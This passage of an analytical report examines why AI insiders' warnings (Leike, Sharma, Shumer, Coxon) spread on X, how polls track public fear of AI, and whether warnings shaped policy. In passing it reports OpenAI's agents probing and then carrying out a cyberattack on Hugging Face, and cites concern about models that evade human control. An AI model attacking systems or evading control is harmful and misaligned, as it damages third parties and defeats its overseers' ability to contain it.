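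One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their dispute is about how large the gap is between an AI that passes the tests and one that can do the work, and next year's test scores can't settle that.

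Time will also be slow to show which group forecasts better. Suppose one group gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 3%, and an observer considers them equally credible. If AGI arrives by then, the observer should put the chance that the first group had the better forecast at 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.03), or 91%. If it doesn't, the second group's chance rises from 50% to only 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.70), or 58%. That outcome would prove wrong anyone who had been certain AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, but it would be weak evidence against someone who had only called it plausible.

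Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has come true and the dates in most of the serious ones have not yet passed. The closest substitute is researchers' long-range milestone forecasts from 2016 and 2023, which were more than twenty years too late in mathematics and too early for laundry-folding robots. An error as large as the one in mathematics, in either direction, would be enough to move the panel's forecast from 2050 to Amodei's 2027 or to the 2070s.

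## Why do some warnings spread and others not?

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 2026 had 28 times as many views after five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Yet Lichtenberg calls the two messages nearly identical, so their wording and argument can't fully explain the difference in views.

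### What X counts as a view

| Text | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation post | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma's resignation letter | February 2026 | About 1 million after 48 hours |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | Over 20 million after 24 hours, later over 80 million |
| Coxon's resignation thread | September 2026 | Nearly 76 million overnight, over 150 million after two days, 169 million after five |

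X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the feed, in a search or on the author's page. The user doesn't have to open it or agree with it, and someone who sees it on a phone and again on a laptop can count twice. Shumer's essay runs to nearly 5,000 words, but a person who scrolled past the opening lines still added one view.

Many retellings treated view counts as counts of people. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated Shumer's 72 million views with more than a third of X's users, which is correct only if every view came from a different person. The podcast Big Questions' *Something Big Is Happening* went further and described 80 million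 downloads.

Likes and reposts at least require a decision. Coxon's thread had about 700,000 likes at 140 million views, according to figures in The Algorithmic Bridge, or one like for every 200 views. Sharma's letter had one repost for every 200 views. Shumer's essay had 18,000 reposts at 40 million views in an early count carried by Ground News, or only one repost for every 2,200 views. Sharma's much smaller audience was therefore more willing to pass his letter on, partly because a post that spreads far beyond its author's circle reaches many people with little interest in the subject.

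Sharma's total is also uncertain. The Frontair View's *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* mentions a thread of his that fifteen million people saw, but it isn't clear whether that thread was the letter. Even fifteen million would be less than a tenth of Coxon's figure. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* came out on their own websites, so they have no comparable view count on X.

### Coxon's thread

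Coxon, who was 27, posted seven linked messages on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. They were his first on X, so he had no established audience there. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that executives soften their language for the press but that he heard the same people "express fear privately".

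According to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive about the resignation at the same time. People could read both Coxon's own words on X and the newspaper's account of them that evening.

By mid-morning the next day in New York, two of Anthropic's senior researchers had publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of the risk. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

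Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's claim that people at AI companies sincerely hold this fear, but they did not supply new evidence that the fear is correct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly described Hubinger's figure as a personal estimate rather than a measurement.

Coxon then appeared on television. Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) shows him on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360*. In an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared the development of AI to *Terminator*. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and senators from both parties responded within about two days. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular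 in the world, happened to come out on the same day as the thread.

Critics responded almost as quickly. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both critics. Forlini agreed that the thread lacked proof and did not name a project that anyone could stop, but she thought it might make speaking out easier for other researchers.

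Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, disputed the forecast on Interconnects. He thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, unlike cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He accepted that Coxon was sincere and that many employees of the leading companies shared his views, but argued that those employees live in an environment that distorts their judgement. He wrote that being right early about how fast AI would improve doesn't make them right about what comes next.

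### Was it a campaign?

Other critics questioned how Coxon's warning was publicised. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry and that an organised network had helped him time his exit. Goertzel, too, thought the fear was sincere. On 24 September, the publication Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with several AI safety clients, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. In *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the claim, which remains unconfirmed, on a conservative forum.

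There was certainly some planning, because a newspaper published an exclusive at the same moment as the post and must have known about it beforehand. Lambert guessed that Coxon had also asked advocacy groups to share the thread. He called the result "opportunistic media coordination" and thought that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected it to go so far.

Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, had a good reply to the suggestion that a campaign manufactured the reach: if money and organisation could buy 100 million views in a day, AI companies would have a much better public image. A publicist can book interviews for someone who is already famous, but that doesn't explain the reach on the first night. The critics may also have had organised help. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks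 on people who warn about AI, but acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

### How Shumer's essay travelled

Shumer wrote his essay for his parents over Super Bowl weekend in February 2026. He had looked for something accurate and readable to send them, but found that Amodei's essays assumed too much technical knowledge, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). He gave Claude several years of essays on AI, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and talked through his ideas aloud for an hour. After several more hours of this, he wrote a draft himself, then asked Claude for criticism and help with wording.

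He posted the essay on X on Tuesday 10 February. It had roughly 40 million views by the time *Fortune* republished it the next morning. *Inc.* covered it, CNBC interviewed him, and the host of Big Questions read the whole text aloud. Gary Marcus's rebuttal appeared when the essay was nearing 50 million views. *Fortune* published Chilson and Frazier's reply nine days after the essay, which had received most of its views by then.

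Shumer was much more cautious in interviews than in his essay. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him as saying, "Even if there is a 20% chance of this happening, people deserve to know." He also said that AI could already do the work of a junior lawyer but wouldn't argue cases in court for years. In *#256*, the writer Haley Nahman described reading the essay in bed with her "chest tightening", before she learned that Shumer had a record of exaggerating what his models could do.

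### Testing the explanations

Sharma announced his resignation on Monday 9 February, a day before Shumer posted on the same platform, so a change in the public's mood can't explain why Shumer got more views. He got perhaps 80 times as many, or at least five times as many if the highest figure for Sharma is right.

Plain language is a better candidate, but it only partly fits. Shumer began with people stockpiling toilet paper before the pandemic, while Sharma wrote a two-page, footnoted letter about "interconnected crises" and announced that he would study poetry, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. But Sharma's phrase "the world is in peril" is also plain, and Coxon's thread, which did far better, asked colleagues whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run", meaning a round of reinforcement learning. Shumer and Coxon each named a concrete loss, a job or a life, and put a date on it,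 whereas Sharma did neither.

A personal sacrifice makes a warning more believable, but it doesn't seem to determine how far the warning spreads. Leike, Sharma and Coxon all left sought-after jobs. Shumer gave up nothing, and he has invested in AI companies that could profit if people believe him. Coxon's thread already had 115 million views when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that he had also given up unvested shares.

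Agreement from colleagues also came too late to explain why Coxon's thread took off. It came within hours, but the thread was already spreading fast that night. Shumer's essay spread without any comparable endorsement from inside a leading company. The agreement probably did more to keep Coxon in the news, because it gave reporters a new story on the second day and made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss him.

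Coordinating with the press is neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to spread. The press covered Shumer's warning after it had already spread. Geoffrey Hinton explained his departure from Google to the *New York Times* in May 2023, and Zoë Hitzig announced hers from OpenAI in the same newspaper two days after Sharma's letter. Both drew a much smaller reaction than Coxon did.

Promotion by X itself is the hardest explanation to test, because only the company's internal records could settle whether it favoured Coxon or Shumer. X's feed recommends posts from strangers, and with no established following Coxon must have depended heavily on those recommendations and on other people's reposts. In 2023 X's engineers also intervened by hand, multiplying the ranking score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 (Platformer, *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*). In June 2026 Musk and X's head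 of product both said that the recommendation algorithm needed rethinking, after a prominent researcher complained that it rewarded aggression (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026). None of this is evidence that X promoted Coxon's or Shumer's posts.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the audience was already angry about data centres. Before February 2026, about equal numbers of Americans supported data centres, opposed them and were indifferent. By the end of March, most opposed them. By September, 64% thought rapid construction was bad and 77% worried about their electricity bills. When Leike resigned in 2024, hardly anyone was measuring opposition to data centres because there was so little of it.

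The timing fits Coxon's and Leike's warnings well, but Shumer's essay spread just as opinion was beginning to turn. People who object to data centres because of electricity bills also don't necessarily fear extinction. The cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face in summer 2026 is more closely related to Coxon's message. Forlini, Lambert and Obsolete all thought it had prepared the public for him. When he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", readers had a recent example in mind.

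Even so, the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, after the same incident, had much less impact. They asked for tools to pace AI development, which is harder to picture than one young man quitting his job because he thinks everybody might die.

The most plausible explanation is that public alarm made a very large response possible in September 2026, and a vivid, personal message drew that response. This is partly guesswork, because four cases are too few to separate six possible causes, especially when several occurred together.

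### Small differences, large gaps

Some of the gap may need no special cause. Suppose a post starts with 100,000 views, and each view leads on average to *r* further views through reposts and recommendations. If *r* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the total is

total views = 100,000 / (1 − *r*)

| Further views per view (*r*) | Total views |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 million |
| 0.98 | 5 million |
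| 0.999 | 100 million |

Between the top and bottom rows, the tendency to spread rises by 11% and the audience grows a hundredfold. Real feeds are more complicated, and *r* can exceed 1 for a while until the post runs out of new people to reach. But the calculation shows why two similar warnings can reach audiences of very different sizes. It's a mistake to assume that such a large difference has an equally large cause, since a slightly better opening line or a quiet news day could be enough.

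### Two kinds of cascade

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how a belief can spread through repetition rather than evidence, in a process called an availability cascade. Someone expresses a belief, other people repeat it, and the more often people hear it, the more plausible it seems. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a danger they often see in headlines feels more probable than one they have read about once. Some also repeat a popular view, or keep quiet about their doubts, to avoid looking foolish or callous.

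A cascade can amplify a true warning as well as a false one, as Lichtenberg notes. But a person who hears about Coxon from CNN, a podcast and three friends has not received five pieces of evidence, because all five accounts go back to the same thread.

An information cascade can happen even among people who reason carefully. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people judge it one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each can also see what earlier people decided, but not their evidence.

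If the first two people disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third person decides as the first did, from their own evidence alone. If the first two agree, the third person should join them even when the third person's own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third verdict then gives no information about the third person's evidence, so the fourth person faces the same choice and also joins in, as does everyone afterwards.

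| First two people | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone follows them to the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone follows them to the wrong answer |
| One of each | 4/9 | The next pair starts again |

A cascade must eventually start, and the chance that it is a wrong one is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer, however many people join it. A person judging alone is wrong one time in three, so copying makes sense for each individual. But it leaves nearly all of the group's evidence unused. If 101 people voted on their own evidence without seeing anyone else's verdict, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. When people can see earlier verdicts, there is a 91% chance that copying has begun by the time six have spoken, and copied verdicts add no new evidence.

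X fits this model only loosely. People repost claims out of fear, amusement or anger as well as belief. Hubinger and Marks also had their own evidence from working at Anthropic, so they weren't merely copying Coxon. But their evidence wasn't fully independent of Coxon's, because all three had worked among the same colleagues and heard many of the same arguments.

### Remembered for spreading

The likely reasons that the best-known warnings spread so widely have little to do with accuracy. In January 2025 the safety researcher Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Coxon used the same metaphor more than a year and a half later. Lichtenberg's account of notable departures does not mention Adler.

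If dramatic warnings spread more easily and come true less often, judging insiders by their famous forecasts will make them look worse than they are. In this invented example, a forecast's accuracy has no direct effect on whether it spreads.

| Type of warning | Number | Come true | Go viral | Go viral and come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Dramatic | 20 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
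| Total | 100 | 42 (42%) | 14 | 3 (21% of viral warnings) |

Someone who saw only the viral warnings would think these forecasters were right half as often as they were. Reading only essays that were rediscovered later would have the opposite effect and make insiders look far too accurate. For example, few members of the public read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay when it came out, and journalists went back to it later because so much of it had come true.

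Grading famous texts can therefore show whether those texts were right, but not how often AI insiders are right in general. Measuring that would require choosing forecasts before knowing how they turned out or how many people saw them. The State of AI Report comes closer to this than any of the viral warnings, because it grades all its yearly predictions, including those nobody shared.

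## Have the warnings changed what the public believes?

From 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's thread, pollsters working for *Politico* asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) had reported a much lower figure three months earlier, when 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

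The polls do not show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. To find out whether a warning changed opinion, pollsters need to ask the same question in the same words before and after it. Our World in Data notes that long-run data of this kind are rare for AI. Coxon posted the thread on the evening of 8 September, so no poll taken before then can show its effect.

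### How large a change is worth noticing?

Two polls can give different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because each one questions only a sample. For an answer that about half of people give, the margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

A poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so its result will be within 3 points of the true figure about 19 times in 20. Two such polls may be off in opposite directions, so the margin for the difference between them is larger, about 4 points (3 × √2). A change smaller than that may be chance.

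In practice the change has to be larger. Pollsters give extra weight to people from underrepresented groups, which makes the results less precise. YouGov (2025), for example, questioned 1,122 Americans in August 2025 and reported a margin of error of 3.9 points, while the formula alone would give 2.9. Two polls like that have to differ by about 5.5 points before the difference exceeds its own margin of error.

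Questioning the same people twice removes much of this noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,241 people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. But both rounds came after Shumer's essay and before Coxon's thread, so they can't provide a before-and-after comparison for either.

### Fears about jobs

Three American pollsters have each asked more than once whether AI will reduce the number of jobs: Quinnipiac University (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Their questions differ, since Pew asks about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next 10, but each pollster's results can be compared over time. All of these polls came before Coxon's thread.

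| Pollster | Expected fewer jobs, earlier poll | Expected fewer jobs, later poll | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 56% (published 16 April 2025) | 70% (19–23 March 2026) | 14 points |
| Pew Research Center | 64% (12–18 August 2024) | 71% (22–28 June 2026) | 7 points |
| Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | 6 points |

Quinnipiac's rise is far too large to be chance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for its 1,397 interviews in March, so two polls with that margin would have to differ by about 4.7 points for the change to be statistically significant. Gallup's rise is weaker evidence, because its figure had been 75% before it dipped to 73%. Still, three separate pollsters would be unlikely to all find an increase if there hadn't been one.

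Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in May 2025, and Shumer published his essay in February 2026. Both dates fall between Quinnipiac's two polls and between Pew's, so the timing fits the idea that the warnings had an effect.

The details of public opinion match the warnings less well. Amodei and Shumer warned about office work, but blue-collar workers in Quinnipiac's March poll were as pessimistic about the number of jobs (73%) as white-collar workers (71%). People who had absorbed the argument, rather than the general mood, might have expected office jobs to suffer more than manual jobs. The poll asked about jobs in general, though, so blue-collar workers may have been thinking of office jobs.

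Most people also did not share Shumer's view of what AI could do. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compared with professionals at various kinds of work, and how it would compare in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, better.

| Work | Better than professionals now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
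| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Providing customer service | 18% | 20% |

Rapid improvement is central to nearly every insider warning, but the two columns are almost the same except for medical diagnosis. Yet 64% of people in the same poll expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs. These answers don't contradict each other, because AI may be able to replace a professional by being cheap and adequate, without being better. They suggest that many people reached the same conclusion as Shumer through different reasoning.

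King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a poll of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, interviewed on 16–22 April 2026. It found that 56% agreed with Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25% agreed with a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030.

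The second figure shows that people weren't simply agreeing with whatever forecast they heard. But the survey was the first in a new series, so it can't show how many people would have agreed before Amodei spoke. Some respondents may have first heard his forecast from the survey itself. Bobby Duffy, who directs the university's Policy Institute, called the public's fear "perhaps no surprise" given predictions like Amodei's, which is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

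### Concern about AI in general

Pew has also asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

| Interviews | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points in less than eight months, then stayed flat for almost three years. The rise coincided with a burst of warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton's when he left Google in May 2023, but also with millions of people trying ChatGPT for the first time. *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027*, Amodei's jobs forecast and Shumer's essay all came out while concern was flat.

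Those later texts therefore had little visible effect on this measure of concern. But Pew's question has only three main answers, so it can't show whether people who were already concerned became more so. Americans became more pessimistic about jobs in the same period, so something more specific than a general fear of AI probably changed their minds.

### Fears of extinction

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction, which asks Britons to choose up to three likely causes of the end of humanity. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). No other cause's share rose between the previous poll and the 2023 one.

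YouGov published the 2023 result shortly after leading AI scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement may have contributed to the jump, but ChatGPT had also come out in the fifteen months since the previous poll.

The share of Britons who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime hardly changed, at around one in ten. AI had moved up the list of possible causes, though nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%. But 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016.

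In the United States, YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. The question is ambiguous, because some people may answer based on how likely they think extinction is and others based on how bad it would be. Changes in the answers over time are still informative as long as the wording stays the same.

In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that the figure was 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults taken from 27 November to 3 December 2024. Concern had fallen even though Leike had resigned from OpenAI and Aschenbrenner had published his essay earlier that year. On a broader question, Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

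Liberals and conservatives moved apart in their concern about AI between 2023 and September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Figures for a poll's subgroups are less certain because fewer people are in each one. If about 300 liberals answered each time, chance could explain a change of about 8 points, but not the 19-point rise among them. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to distinguish from chance. The liberals' rise can't be credited to Coxon, because the comparison covers three years and much of the increase may have come before the thread.

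Party politics is another possible cause. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence had barely changed. During that time, a Republican president took office, promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, which probably influenced many voters.

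But if party loyalty were the only cause, we would expect conservatives' fear of extinction to have fallen as liberals' rose, and it hardly changed. The warnings may have raised concern among everyone while politics lowered it among conservatives. These polls are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

### After Coxon's thread

Only one of the polls published in the three weeks after the thread can be cleanly compared with a recent figure. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March and 44% in April 2025. Quinnipiac published its March results a week after the last interview. If it took about as long in September, the interviews took place well after 8 September.

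The two-point fall is well within the margin of error, so this measure shows no effect from one of the most widely seen warnings ever published about AI. The warning may still have changed some minds. Coxon wrote about extinction, and a person can expect AI to be useful day to day and still believe it will eventually kill everyone. Quinnipiac also could reliably detect only changes of about 4.7 points or more, which is nearly 13 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The thread could therefore have persuaded several million Americans without the poll showing it.

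Questions closer to Coxon's subject lack a recent baseline. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but it reported no result for that question in March. *Politico*'s 63% also has no earlier figure for comparison.

YouGov's summaries describe rising concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers interviews from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the same week as a series of warnings. Any rise since an earlier poll would also reflect other events in between, such as the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On the day *Politico* published its poll, newspapers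 were reporting that the agents had begun probing the company two months before the attack.

People seem to believe that the warnings are sincere. About half of respondents in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Americans were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33%), which was closer to what Coxon feared.

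The September polls also show how much results depend on the answers offered. When *Politico* offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Many who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll might have preferred a slowdown if offered one.

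### Other possible causes

Several things besides the warnings could have changed people's minds, including direct experience with AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac. In 2023, 63% of frequent users told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. This doesn't prove that using AI causes worry, because frequent users may also read more about it. Pew's measure of general concern also did not rise as AI use spread.

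Layoffs and weak hiring are a more likely explanation than insider warnings for the rise in fears about jobs. In the King's College London study, 22% of British employers said they had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of British adults were worried about employment, up 13 points from a year earlier, at a time when one in eight employers had recently made redundancies.

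Young people, who have had the most trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI, have also changed their views the most. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes the same trend. Difficulty finding work could have made young people more pessimistic even if they had never read a viral essay on X.

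Personal experience can't explain the whole rise. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers worried that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025. Most people who expected job losses had apparently not seen a threat to their own work, so they must have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from friends, news about layoffs or the warnings themselves. This is probably the best polling evidence that public discussion of AI, including the warnings, affected what people believed about jobs.

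Data centres gave people another reason to dislike AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Of the opponents, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% mentioned water, concerns largely unrelated to superintelligence.

Americans have also become more negative about AI in areas that the best-known warnings hardly mentioned. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% between April 2025 and March 2026, almost the same increase as for daily life. If the warnings about jobs were the main cause, views about schools would probably have changed less, so a general loss of goodwill towards AI fits these results better.

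### What an experiment could add

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of a warning from that of other events in the same month. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either Coxon's thread or an article on an unrelated subject, then ask both groups the same questions. On average, the groups would differ only in what they had read. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second feared extinction, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points. The researchers would need to question everyone again weeks later to see whether the effect had lasted.

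By the same sampling formula, an effect of less than about 4 points could be chance with 1,100 people in each group. Even a clear result would only show what happens when people read the whole text in a survey, which is quite different from scrolling past its opening lines.

Engagious (2026) tested a closely related argument while studying how to persuade Americans to support AI safety policies. In the first round, respondents read that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. That matches the divide in YouGov's polls and supports the idea that warnings from inside the industry affect the two groups differently. But people can call an argument convincing without changing their minds, and the result doesn't show how long any effect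 lasted.

Engagious also found that respondents supported all six of the policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Other polls suggest that support for regulation was already high before September. In March, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, a rise that barely exceeds the margin of error. Warnings about extinction may add less to support for regulation than the people issuing them hope, because most people already want it for other reasons.

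### Belief without priority

Believing that AI might end humanity doesn't seem to make people treat it as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

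These figures make it possible to compare voters who expected extinction with those who did not.

| | Share of all voters | Named AI as a top issue | Rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought AI extinction likely | 27% | 2% | 2 ÷ 27 = 7% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 4% | 4 ÷ 73 = 5% |

The first group was hardly more likely than the second to treat AI as a priority, and the difference could easily come from rounding. Most of the voters who cared most about AI as a political issue did not expect it to kill everyone. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills.

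Part of the explanation is that people can agree a disaster is likely without ranking it above other concerns, whereas choosing two top issues means leaving out others, such as prices or health care, that voters deal with every week. The Argument's figure also doesn't show whether people expected the disaster in five years or five hundred. Some people who call extinction likely may have given it little thought before a pollster asked.

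Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. He compares this to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but they did not show beforehand how much it would hurt Republicans.

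British polls found something similar in 2023. In the spring, with extinction in the headlines, only 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI concerned the apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. That autumn, the government hosted an international summit on AI safety and warnings filled the news again. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported nearly the same figures then, 18% and 50%.

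The Argument's interviews took place three months before Coxon's thread and before the attack on Hugging Face, so AI may since have become a higher priority for voters. Asking the question again would show whether it has.

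## Have the warnings changed policy?

A policy that follows a warning may have nothing to do with it. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September 2026. If they introduced 50 a year at random times, the chance that at least one would appear in the two weeks after a given warning would be 1 − e^(−50 × 2/52), or about 85%. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence than for proving it. For example, the 1964 memorandum could not have prompted President Johnson's request for an automation commission, because he had already made it.

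The claim that a warning influenced policy is stronger when officials cite the text, their measure adopts an idea specific to it, and other causes are weak. Citation alone isn't enough, because a politician may just be quoting the warning to support something already planned.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted if the laboratories refused. That April, a group of European Parliament members working on AI law did cite the letter when they called for a world summit on AI, though they found parts of it alarmist.

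The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was a single sentence, so politicians could quote it in full. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in September, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, did so in October, a few days before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their declaration was not binding, but Britain also set up a public institute to test advanced models.

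Sunak's government announced the summit eight days after the statement came out. But it had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, and six days before the statement, Sunak had discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who all signed it. Their private meeting might have led to a summit even if there had been no public warning.

The link to President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is weaker. Biden required companies to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and his order defined risky models to include those that could evade human control. The statement's signatories shared the concern about control but did not propose a reporting rule. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the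 order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### A Manhattan Project and a vice president

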